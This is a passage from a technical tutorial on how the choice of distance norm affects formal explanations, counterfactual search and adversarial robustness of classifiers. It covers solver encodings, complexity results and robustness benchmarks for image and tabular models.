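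The gap can be very large when there are more features. The earlier image classifier has 784 pixels, all with a weight of 1, and a score of 1 at the instance. Its minimum distances are 1 under ℓ1, 1/28 under ℓ2 and 1/784 under ℓ∞. At twice those distances, a contrastive explanation has one pixel under ℓ1, 197 under ℓ2 and 393 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, each pixel can lower the score by 2/784, so 392 pixels only reach the boundary and one more is needed to cross it. Any set of 393 pixels is therefore an explanation, and there are far too many such sets to list.

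Matching radii this way shows how the norms behave, but it does not help a lender decide how large a change to consider, because twice the minimum distance may be a small change for one applicant and a large one for another.

### Why a larger radius can remove an explanation

A larger radius admits every input that a smaller one does, so any feature set that can change the class within the smaller radius can also do so within the larger one. However, the list of contrastive explanations can lose members as the radius grows, as Izza and colleagues show with a two-feature example.

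A classifier takes two features, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the instance is (1, 1), with class 1. The classifier returns class 0 for (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and class 1 for every other input. Under ℓ∞ with a radius of 0.5, the only adversarial example is (0.5, 0.5). Both features have to change, so the only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}. A radius of 1 also includes (0, 1) and (1, 0), so changing either feature alone can change the class, and the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}. Changing both features can still change the class, but {1, 2} is no longer minimal.

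By duality, the abductive explanations change from {1} and {2} to {1, 2}. At the smaller radius, fixing either feature is enough to keep the class, but at the larger radius both must be fixed.

Whether {1, 2} ever appears in this example depends on the norm. Under ℓ1, all three adversarial examples are at distance 1, so the single-feature explanations appear at the same radius as the pair and exclude it. Under ℓ2, (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.707 away and the other two are 1 away, so {1, 2} appears first and then disappears, as it does under ℓ∞.

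ℓ1 can also lose explanations if the class regions are irregular enough. In another of the paper's examples the contrastive explanations under ℓ1 are {1, 2} and {2, 3} at a radius of 1, but {1} and {3} at 1.5. Feature 2 goes from being in every contrastive explanation to being in none. Someone who asked whether that feature was relevant would get opposite answers at the two radii. Under ℓ0, on the other hand, a larger radius only ever adds contrastive explanations, because it only raises the limit on their size.

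The number of abductive explanations does not follow a simple pattern either. In the three-feature example under ℓ∞, it falls from three to two to one as the radius grows, then rises again, although Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never falls. The size of the smallest abductive explanation cannot fall as the radius grows, because any set that guarantees the class within a larger radius also does so within a smaller one. The average size usually rises too. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the mean size of explanations for images of handwritten digits rose from about 88 to 219 as the radius went from 0.008 to 0.012. The explanation a particular program returns can still shrink. Under ℓ∞, a program might return {2, 3} at a radius of 0.45 but would have to return {1} at 0.6.

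### Choosing and reporting a radius

Huang and Marques-Silva advise choosing the radius by how much of the input space the explanation should cover or how robust the decision needs to be. For example, suppose each scaled feature in a lender's records could be wrong by up to 0.02, independently of the others. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.02 then covers exactly the possible errors. A contrastive explanation is a set of entries whose errors could together have changed the decision. An abductive explanation is a set of entries that a clerk could verify to be sure of the decision, whatever the errors in the rest.

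If the purpose is advice, the radius can represent the most an applicant could do. Someone who can put aside £250 a month for two years has £6,000 to divide between paying off debts and saving, which gives an ℓ1 radius of 6 when both are measured in thousands of pounds. If the purpose is to understand the classifier's rule, with no limit on the size of a change, ℓ0 with a radius of m is the natural choice.

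Discrete features also set a lower limit on useful radii. No feature can change if the ℓ0 radius is below 1 or the ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the smallest step in any feature. In an experiment on digit images whose pixel values moved in steps of 0.61, Izza and Marques-Silva set the ℓ∞ radius at 0.62, just enough for one step.

The next task is to find the instance's minimum distance to a change of class, which can vary greatly between instances. Izza and Marques-Silva trained a classifier with one feature on the values 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and its prediction changes at about 0.695. A radius of 0.1 returns a contrastive explanation for 0.7 but for none of the other four values. For 0, the radius would have to be almost 0.7. They also prove that a classifier with real-valued features, unless it always gives the same answer, has some inputs with an adversarial example at every positive radius.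 No fixed radius is therefore small enough to make every input robust.

If the intended radius is below the minimum distance, the program should report that no input within the radius has a different class. The program for contrastive explanations by Izza and Marques-Silva checks for this first and, if it is the case, reports that the radius is too small. Silently increasing the radius until something appears would change the question to how far away the nearest change of class is, which an applicant may want to know separately.

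Trying nearby radii shows how much the list of explanations depends on the exact radius. In the three-feature example, ℓ2 returns {1, 2, 3} only between about 0.471 and 0.485, so a small change to a radius of 0.48 can change the answer. If the radius is exactly on a threshold, even a rounding error can change what the program returns.

The range of radii over which the list stays the same can be found without testing every possible set:

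- The lower end is the largest threshold among the contrastive explanations, since below it at least one of them could not change the class.
- For the upper end, take each abductive explanation in turn and find the threshold of the features outside it. The smallest of these thresholds is the upper end, because beyond it one of the guarantees fails.

Under ℓ∞ with a radius of 0.45, the contrastive explanations {1, 2} and {1, 3} both have a threshold of 0.4. The abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, and the features outside them have thresholds of 1 and 0.5 respectively. The explanations are therefore the same for every radius above 0.4 and up to 0.5. This method requires listing every explanation of both kinds, which may take too long for a classifier with many features.

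An alternative is to show results for several radii. *VeriX* (2022) uses a colour map of an image to show which pixels become irrelevant as the permitted change in brightness falls from 100 to 10 to 5 per cent. The paper warns that too large a radius leaves very few irrelevant pixels, and too small a radius can make nearly all pixels irrelevant. The map lets the user choose a radius after seeing its effect, which is useful for exploring a classifier. But a lender defending a decision should fix the radius beforehand. Otherwise it could pick whichever radius keeps an awkward feature out of the explanation.

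A report needs to state the scaling and the norm as well as the radius. Huang and Marques-Silva give radii of 0.05 and 0.1 for their experiments on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but describe the norm only as the robustness tool's default, so a reader has to look up the tool to learn which norm they used. For the three-feature classifier, a complete statement might be: "With unscaled features and the ℓ∞ norm, the class first changes at a distance of just over 0.333. Within a radius of 0.45, the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the list is the same for any radius above 0.4 and up to 0.5."

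The report should also say whether the search finished. When a robustness tool runs out of time while testing a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature in the abductive set. The set still guarantees the class within the radius, but it may contain features that a longer search would have removed.

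## Computing explanations under each distance

The norm partly determines how long a search for a counterfactual takes and whether it finishes. The program must find an input that receives a different class and is close enough to the instance. The norm defines the second condition, which can rule out some kinds of solver.

### Distances as constraints

Let δ = x − v be the change from the instance. The table shows how to encode the solver constraint that limits δ to a radius ε or, for ℓ0, to at most k changed features.

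| Distance | Constraints | Extra variables | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −t_i ≤ δ_i ≤ t_i for every feature, and t₁ + … + t_m ≤ ε | one number t_i per feature | linear |
| ℓ2 | δ₁² + … + δ_m² ≤ ε² | none | quadratic |
| ℓ∞ | −ε ≤ δ_i ≤ ε for every feature | none | linear |
| ℓ0 | −U_i z_i ≤ δ_i ≤ U_i z_i for every feature, and z₁ + … + z_m ≤ k | one yes-or-no variable z_i per feature | linear, with whole numbers |

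Under ℓ1, t_i is at least the absolute change in feature i, so limiting the sum of the t_i limits the total change. To find the nearest counterfactual, the program minimises that sum instead. For ℓ∞, it replaces ε with a variable and minimises that variable. With the three-feature classifier, minimising t₁ + t₂ + t₃ subject to 4δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃ ≤ −2 is a linear program, which standard solvers handle routinely. The solution is again (−0.5, 0, 0).

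For ℓ0, z_i is 1 if feature i may change and 0 if it may not, and U_i is the largest change the user permits in that feature. Solvers usually begin by letting each z_i be a fraction. The smallest fraction that permits a change of δ_i is |δ_i|/U_i, so this first step minimises a scaled ℓ1 distance. The solver then splits the problem into cases until every z_i is 0 or 1, which is the source of the extra work.

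Encoding the classifier may itself require yes-or-no variables. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit adds a choice between two cases. A decision tree adds a choice of leaf. With such classifiers, minimizing even the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and minimizing the ℓ2 distance is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

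### Gradient search

Wachter and colleagues' method avoids these constraints by repeatedly adjusting the input in the direction that most reduces the sum of prediction error and distance. This takes little compute even for large networks, but it requires a slope to follow. Squared ℓ2 distance has one everywhere. ℓ1 has a kink where a feature is unchanged, so simple gradient steps tend to leave tiny changes behind. The slope of ℓ∞ involves only the feature with the largest change. ℓ0 is flat except for sudden jumps, as is a decision tree's output.

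Gradient search also cannot show that the adversarial example it finds is the nearest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that one may still exist even if the search finds nothing. An exact solver can prove that none exists. Some programs use both methods. For example, SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), first runs a gradient search for an adversarial example and then tries to prove that there is none.

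### MACE's binary search

MACE, the program by Karimi and colleagues, encodes both the classifier and the distance as logical formulas. For example, a ReLU unit with input z and output z′ becomes the formula (z ≥ 0 and z′ = z) or (z < 0 and z′ = 0). MACE passes the formulas to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a combination of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver can determine whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, so MACE searches for the nearest one by running the solver repeatedly, halving the range of possible distances each time.

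Suppose distances run from 0 to 1 and the nearest counterfactual is at 0.14, which was the distance of counterfactual C under ℓ1 divided by the number of features. The first five queries go like this:

| Distance tested | Counterfactual within it? | The nearest one lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | no | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | yes | 0.125 and 0.1875 |
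| 0.15625 | yes | 0.125 and 0.15625 |

Ten queries reduce the range to less than 0.001, because ten halvings divide it by 1,024. When the solver returns a counterfactual, the published algorithm lowers the upper end of the range to the distance it has just tested. The counterfactual may be much closer than that, so using its actual distance would often save queries.

Each "no" comes with a proof that the formula has no solution, so no counterfactual exists at or below the lower end of the range. Stopping the search above after five queries would give a counterfactual at a distance of at most 0.156 and a proof that none lies within 0.125. The proof covers only counterfactuals that meet the user's other constraints, so if the user has fixed age, a closer counterfactual with a different age may exist.

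ℓ2 is missing from the distances that MACE can combine. The reason is probably that Karimi and colleagues' formulas contain only linear arithmetic, for which they note that efficient methods exist, and ℓ2 would add squares.

### One contrastive explanation from many yes-or-no answers

MACE returns a counterfactual, but a program can find a contrastive explanation within a radius by repeatedly calling a robustness tool that can hold chosen features at their current values. The simplest method starts with every feature free to change, then fixes them one at a time, each time checking whether an adversarial example still exists. If one does, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the feature is necessary, and the program frees it again. The features that are free at the end form a contrastive explanation.

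For the three-feature classifier under ℓ∞ with a radius of 0.45, the search goes as follows:

1. Fixing feature 1 leaves {2, 3} free, which cannot change the class, so feature 1 is necessary.
2. Fixing feature 2 leaves {1, 3} free, which can change the class, so feature 2 stays fixed.
3. Fixing feature 3 as well leaves only {1} free, which cannot change the class, so feature 3 is necessary.

The result is {1, 3}. Testing feature 3 before feature 2 would have given {1, 2}, so the order of testing determines which explanation the user sees.

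Izza and Marques-Silva describe this search in reverse. Their program starts with every feature fixed and permanently frees a feature if doing so allows no adversarial example. This produces an abductive explanation, and Izza and colleagues use the same procedure for that purpose in their companion paper. To produce a contrastive explanation, a program has to start with every feature free and permanently fix a feature if an adversarial example still exists.

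Errors by the robustness tool affect the two kinds of explanation differently. A wrong "yes" is easy to catch, because the tool returns an input that anyone can run through the classifier. In a contrastive explanation, a wrong "no" makes the program keep a superfluous feature, but changing the features in the set can still change the class. In an abductive explanation, a wrong "no" can destroy the guarantee. This matters because some tools return "no" without a proof. SobolBox, one of the entries Ladner and colleagues describe, can do so from sampling and optimisation alone.

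### Halving and parallel search

Checking the features one at a time takes one call per feature, or 784 for a small image. Binary search can take far fewer if the explanation is small. The program orders the features and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch of the list that can change the class. The last feature in that stretch is necessary, because the stretch could not change the class without it. The program keeps this feature free, permanently fixes every feature after it, and repeats the search on the features before it until the features it has kept free are enough to change the class.

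Finding the end of a stretch by binary search takes about log₂ m calls for m pixels, or ten for 784. An explanation with 10 pixels therefore takes about 100 calls. One with 186 pixels could take more than 1,800, which is more than testing every pixel would take.

SwiftCXp, Izza and Marques-Silva's parallel version, makes many calls at once. With 30 processors and 784 features, its first round tests initial stretches of 26, 52, 78 and so on up to 780 features. The answers narrow the end of the stretch to at most 26 positions, and a second round tests all of them. The two rounds replace about ten successive calls. The paper's prose gives the correct rule for the update after each round, but the printed pseudo-code mistakenly looks for the shortest stretch without an adversarial example, which is the rule for abductive explanations.

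Once the number of candidates falls below a preset share of the features, SwiftCXp switches to a different test. It takes up to 30 candidates and fixes each one in a separate call, leaving all the other candidates free. If no call finds an adversarial example, all the tested candidates are necessary, and the program keeps them all at once. If several calls find one, the program can drop only one of the features fixed in those calls, because two features may each be dispensable only while the other is free. This is true of features 2 and 3 in the example above.

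Izza and Marques-Silva also narrow the search at the start by ignoring every pixel that the first adversarial example left unchanged. They can do this because the features that change in any adversarial example include a contrastive explanation.

### The SwiftCXp tests

Izza and Marques-Silva tested SwiftCXp on neural networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or traffic signs (GTSRB), always under ℓ∞. SwiftCXp ran 30 calls in parallel, while halving ran one at a time. Both had a limit of four hours per image, and SwiftCXp finished on every image.

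| Network | ε | Average features, SwiftCXp | Average time, SwiftCXp | Average time, halving | Timeouts, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gtsrb-dense | 0.15 | 216 | 68 s | none finished | 100% |
| gtsrb-convSmall | 0.008 | 130 | 18 s | none finished | 100% |
| mnist-denseSmall | 0.08 | 66 | 91 s | 75 s | 35% |
| mnist-dense | 0.08 | 186 | 588 s | 611 s | 20% |
| mnist-conv | 0.15 | 572 | 933 s | none finished | 100% |

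SwiftCXp finished more often than halving, but it was not faster. On the two networks where halving sometimes finished, the average times were similar, even though SwiftCXp had 30 times as many processes. The times for halving must leave out the images on which it ran out of time, since its slowest result on mnist-denseSmall took only 77 seconds.

Halving was also a weak baseline for explanations this large. It averaged 1,235 calls on mnist-dense, where testing one pixel at a time would have needed at most 784 after the initial check. Izza and colleagues did compare their parallel method with one-at-a-time search for abductive explanations. The parallel method cut the average time from 63 to 12 seconds on gtsrb-dense, but only from 151 to 137 seconds on mnist-dense. It also always finished within four hours on two larger networks where one-at-a-time search never did.

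In the caption of the SwiftCXp results table, Izza and Marques-Silva call these abductive explanations. The caption is probably a leftover from the companion paper, because the surrounding text discusses contrastive explanations and the numbers differ from the companion paper's, where abductive explanations for mnist-dense averaged 229 pixels. As of January 2026, only the original December 2024 version of the paper was available.

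The figure of 572 pixels for mnist-conv, 73 per cent of the image, is also questionable because the table lists starting sets that average 72 per cent of the pixels, or about 564. An explanation cannot be larger than the set it was found in, so the two averages may cover different images, or one of them may be wrong. Either way, the search removed hardly any pixels, which is plausible if the radius is only just above the minimum distance, where ℓ∞ tends to need nearly every feature.

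### Finding a smallest set

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the explanation with the fewest features. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5, the three-feature classifier has the contrastive explanations {1} and {2, 3}. A search that tests one feature at a time, starting with feature 1, finds that {2, 3} can change the class without it, fixes feature 1 permanently, and returns {2, 3}. No feature can be dropped from that set, but {1} is smaller.

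To find a smallest contrastive explanation, Izza and Marques-Silva use the fact that every contrastive explanation contains a feature from every abductive one. Their program lists the abductive explanations found so far and picks a smallest set that contains a feature from each. If changing the features in that set cannot change the class, the remaining features guarantee the class. The program reduces those features to a new abductive explanation, adds it to the list and picks again. In the example, suppose the program has found {1, 2} and picks {2}. Changing feature 2 alone cannot change the class, which yields the abductive explanation {1, 3}. The only feature in both {1, 2} and {1, 3} is 1, and changing it can change the class, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. No contrastive explanation can be smaller than the one found this way, because each must also contain a feature from every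 set on the list.

They also give a formula that a solver can use directly to find an input within the radius that changes as few features as possible. As printed, however, the formula requires the input to have the same class as the instance, κ(x) = c. The instance itself meets that requirement with no changes, so the answer would always be the empty set. The condition should be κ(x) ≠ c.

Finding a smallest abductive explanation can be much harder than finding an irreducible one, from which no feature can be removed. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proves this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority class among its k closest training examples. Under ℓ2, with k fixed, finding an irreducible explanation takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a smallest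 one is NP-hard under every norm covered in the paper, so no known method takes polynomial time in all cases.

The proof starts from a graph. Each vertex becomes a feature, and the training examples are placed so that the class can change whenever the features at both ends of an edge are free to vary. Guaranteeing the class therefore means fixing at least one end of every edge. Finding the fewest vertices that achieve this is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

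### Thirteen pixels

Barceló and colleagues also give an example in which a classifier uses the single nearest training image to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, in images of 784 black or white pixels. For one image of a 4, the closest counterfactual under Hamming distance changes 13 pixels and is classified as a 9. Those 13 pixels are therefore a smallest contrastive explanation.

The gap between 13 pixels and the averages of 186 and 572 is consistent with the difference between the norms. Under Hamming distance a pixel can go all the way from black to white, while under ℓ∞ with a radius of 0.08 no pixel can change by more than 0.08. But the experiments also differ in other ways. The 13 pixels come from a search for the smallest set on one image, using a nearest-neighbour classifier with two classes. The averages come from neural networks with ten classes, and from sets that cannot be reduced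 but may not be the smallest. Running both searches on the same network would show how much of the gap is due to the norm.

### Shared budgets and hard problems

A bound on a finite norm such as ℓ1 or ℓ2 limits the combined change across all features, which can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Wang and colleagues show this for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. Each stump adds one of two amounts to a total score, depending on which side of a threshold a single feature lies.

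Suppose the score is 4.5 and the class changes when it falls below zero. Three features can lower it, but only by crossing their thresholds:

| Feature | Change needed to cross | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

Under ℓ∞, the limit applies to each feature separately, so the program can choose each feature's most damaging value independently. A radius of 4 lets features 1 and 2 cross, which lowers the score by 5 and changes the class. Under ℓ0, the program takes features in order of how much each can lower the score, largest first. Features 3 and 2 are enough to change the class, so the minimum is two. Both methods take polynomial time.

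Under ℓ1, the program must find a combination of feature changes that lowers the score enough while keeping the total change within the limit. Here the smallest such combination changes features 1 and 2, for a total of 7. This is the knapsack problem of packing items of enough value into a bag with a weight limit. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, and the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The same argument works for every finite positive p, with the p-th power of each change as its weight. Wang and colleagues offer a faster approximation that divides the limit into small steps. It may fail to confirm that a robust ensemble is robust, but it never certifies one that is not.

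For nearest-neighbour classifiers, ℓ2 is the easy case. An input x is closer to example a than to example b when ‖x − a‖² < ‖x − b‖². When both sides are expanded, the ‖x‖² terms cancel, leaving an inequality that is linear in x. The inputs that the classifier assigns to a different class therefore form regions with flat sides. Barceló and colleagues use convex quadratic programming to find the nearest point in each region, then keep the closest of these points. This takes polynomial time when k, the number of neighbours, is fixed.

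Under ℓ1 the same question is NP-complete, even with one training example in each class. The proof again uses the knapsack problem, and the numbers above can illustrate it. Let the instance be (0, 0, 0), and let the two examples be (2.75, 3.625, 4.5), which is closer, and (3, 4, 5). Raising a feature reduces both distances equally until it reaches the first example's value. Raising it further favours the second example until it reaches that example's value, after which both distances grow equally. Each feature therefore behaves almost like a stump. Moving to (3, 4, 0) makes the second example closer, at a distance of 5 against 5.125 for the first. Moving to (0, 0, 5) does not, since the second example is then at a distance of 7 and the first at 6.875.

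This result uses ℓ1 both to find the classifier's neighbours and to measure the size of the change. The difficulty comes from the first use. If the classifier found neighbours with ℓ2 instead, the regions would have flat sides, and a linear program could find the nearest point in each under ℓ1.

Barceló and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard under Hamming distance when every feature is 0 or 1. On such features Hamming distance equals squared ℓ2, so linear inequalities still describe the regions. But the counterfactual's features must also be 0 or 1, and quadratic programming does not ensure that. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and in their experiments solvers found explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes.

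Explanations for a single decision tree are easy to compute under every norm. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and moving each feature that lies outside the box's limits to the nearest limit gives the nearest point in the box. That point is nearest under all four distances because it makes every change as small as possible. The norm matters only when comparing leaves. Checking the leaves of a tree with n nodes and d features takes time proportional to n × d.

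| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear | linear |
| Ensemble of one-split trees | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, using the same distance | NP-hard for 0/1 features | NP-complete | polynomial | not studied |

No norm is the easiest for every classifier. ℓ2 is easy for nearest neighbours and hard for one-split trees.

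Another option is to change the classifier. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, train ensembles in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than twice the radius apart. No permitted change to one feature can then cross thresholds in two trees, so a program can analyse each tree separately and combine the results. Verification takes polynomial time under any of the norms, but the ensembles are somewhat less accurate.

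### The norms that current tools accept

The available tools for neural networks are best suited to ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and boxes are the usual way to describe inputs to a verifier. Fixing a feature for an explanation only requires setting its two limits to the same value.

The competition's file format has reinforced this. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part using the VNN-LIB format. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 of that format could not express linear arithmetic constraints, which an ℓ1 ball requires. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows both these constraints and nonlinear operations, so it can describe ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. But all 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition were still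 available in version 1.0, and the tools fell back on that version when they encountered unfamiliar constructs. A developer could therefore do well in the main track without supporting ℓ1 or ℓ2 balls.

Individual tools may accept other norms through their own interfaces, and no deep mathematical obstacle prevents this. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a network's output. The dual norm gives the lowest value of a linear function over a ball of any p-norm, as it did for the straight boundary. A user of a box-only tool can also add the ℓ1 distance to the network as an extra output, because two ReLU units can compute an absolute value exactly. The tool then searches the surrounding box for an input that changes the class and keeps this output at or below ε, although the search may be slower.

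The 2026 competition also began requiring counterexample inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, which could enlarge the ball, so that one tool proved a network robust while another received credit for an adversarial example just outside the original radius. A user who checks explanations near a threshold should also allow no tolerance.

Explanation programs reflect these limits. Izza and Marques-Silva define their explanations for any norm but report tests only under ℓ∞. *ReasonX* offers ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and MACE adds ℓ0. The published sizes of explanations for neural networks may therefore depend as much on the norm the tools handle best as on the networks. A lender with twenty features and a small model has less reason to accept ℓ∞ by default, since a mixed-integer or SMT solver can often handle ℓ0 or ℓ1 directly.

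## Choosing the distance for adversarial examples on images

For a loan applicant, the norm measured the effort needed to make a change. Changing the pixels of a photograph takes almost no effort, so research on images instead uses the norm to keep the change so small that a person would still see the same thing. If the classifier then gives a different answer, it has made a mistake. The norm works for this purpose only to the extent that images a small distance apart look the same to people.

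### The same image under four limits

The images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is usually 1/255, because computers store each value as one of 256 levels.

An ℓ0 limit allows drastic changes to a few colour values, and an ℓ∞ limit allows a faint change to all of them. Limits on ℓ1 and ℓ2 allow either kind, but the squaring in ℓ2 makes large changes use up the limit faster.

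| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value changes by 1/255 | 3,072 | 12.05 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Four pixels go from black to white | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |

The first two changes have almost the same ℓ2 size (8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 and √3 ≈ 1.73), but one is a faint change across the whole picture and the other is a white dot. The last two have almost the same ℓ1 size, although the first of them changes every value by only the smallest amount a stored image allows.

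In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) give the usual limits for CIFAR-10 as 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. None of these balls contains another. The ℓ∞ ball includes the first change in the table, which far exceeds the other two limits. The ℓ1 ball allows four pixels to change from black to white, which exceeds both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ limits. The ℓ2 ball allows one colour value to change by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3/255.

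Papers differ on what ℓ0 counts. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines it as the number of coordinates that differ and equates this with the number of altered pixels, which is correct only for greyscale images. In a colour image, one altered pixel can mean three altered features. Some attacks treat the three colour values as a group and count pixels. A limit of ten pixels then allows up to 30 features to change, while changing ten features alters between four and ten pixels. Anyone making a claim about ℓ0 on colour images therefore has to state whether it counts pixels or features.

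### How the limits came into use

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used ℓ2 to measure the first widely known adversarial examples for neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then used ℓ∞ because, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), digital sensors do not register changes below a certain size in any one pixel. The paper calls ℓ∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" because what a human observer notices also depends on how many pixels change.

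Papernot and colleagues limited the number of altered pixels in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner published attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in 2017. Attacks using the ℓ1 norm came last. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) identifies an attack by Chen and colleagues as the leading ℓ1 attack of the time. That attack used the same elastic net penalty as the Contrastive Explanation Method.

### What robustness to one norm guarantees

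Robustness within one ball carries over to any ball inside it, but for the usual limits on a 32 × 32 colour image, the largest balls that fit are small:

| Robust within | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 radius 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8/255 |

Robustness at the usual ℓ∞ limit therefore guarantees almost nothing at the usual ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits. Robustness at the usual ℓ1 limit of 12 does give a useful guarantee under ℓ0. Each value can change by at most 1, so changing up to 12 values, or four whole pixels, keeps the ℓ1 distance within that limit.

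Robustness to one norm may work against robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class, while many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it and contain a lot of random noise.

Suppose the data has one strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features, which average 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign almost always matches the class. An ℓ∞ change of 0.06 can shift every weak feature's average to that of the other class, which reverses the average sum but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 change of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1,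 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is therefore robust under ℓ∞ but not ℓ1, while the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features.

No classifier can avoid this. An input of class +1 has a strong feature that is usually +1 and, after the ℓ∞ attack on its weak features, weak features that average −0.03. An input of class −1 has the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack on its strong feature, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

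Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data. In their experiments on real images, the conflict was milder. They used adversarial training, which creates adversarial examples while the classifier is learning and teaches it to label them correctly. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every attack tried within the radius.

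| Training | ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | ℓ1 radius 7.84 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Against ℓ1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against the worse of the two for each image | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If there were no conflict, one classifier could match the specialists and reach 66.2 per cent against both attacks. Training on both fell about five points short, but did far better than ℓ∞ training alone.

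The gap was much wider on MNIST. Specialists resisted attacks on 91.1 per cent of images under ℓ∞, 78.5 under ℓ1 and 71.8 under ℓ2, while the best joint classifier resisted all three attacks on only 52.4 per cent. Part of the gap came from the training method. To resist ℓ∞ attacks, the networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels over the threshold, but a gradient-based search has no gradient to follow there. Training with gradient-based attacks therefore made the classifier look robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2 when it was not, a failure known as gradient masking.

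An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, for instance by using half of each limit. On a linear classifier this doesn't help the attacker, because the effect of the mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes lowered the joint classifier's accuracy only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent.

### Robust accuracy by norm in 2026

Later methods train against several norms more efficiently. Maini, Wong and Kolter published a method for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together in 2020, and Croce and Hein later trained networks for ℓ1. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested one network of each kind, both with the same architecture. The ℓ1 network classified 87.1 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the three-norm network 81.7 per cent. Broader protection may have reduced accuracy on unaltered images, although the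 training recipes also differed. *S2O* (2026) reports further gains in union accuracy, the percentage of images on which a classifier resists attacks in all three norms, which cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate figures.

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust classifiers under all four norms. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, on 1,000 images for each model and norm:

| Training | ℓ1 radius 12 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 |
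|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, best ℓ∞ result | 9.5 | 70.1 | 67.9 |
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 network | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 network | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| ℓ1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together (Maini and colleagues) | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| ℓ0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

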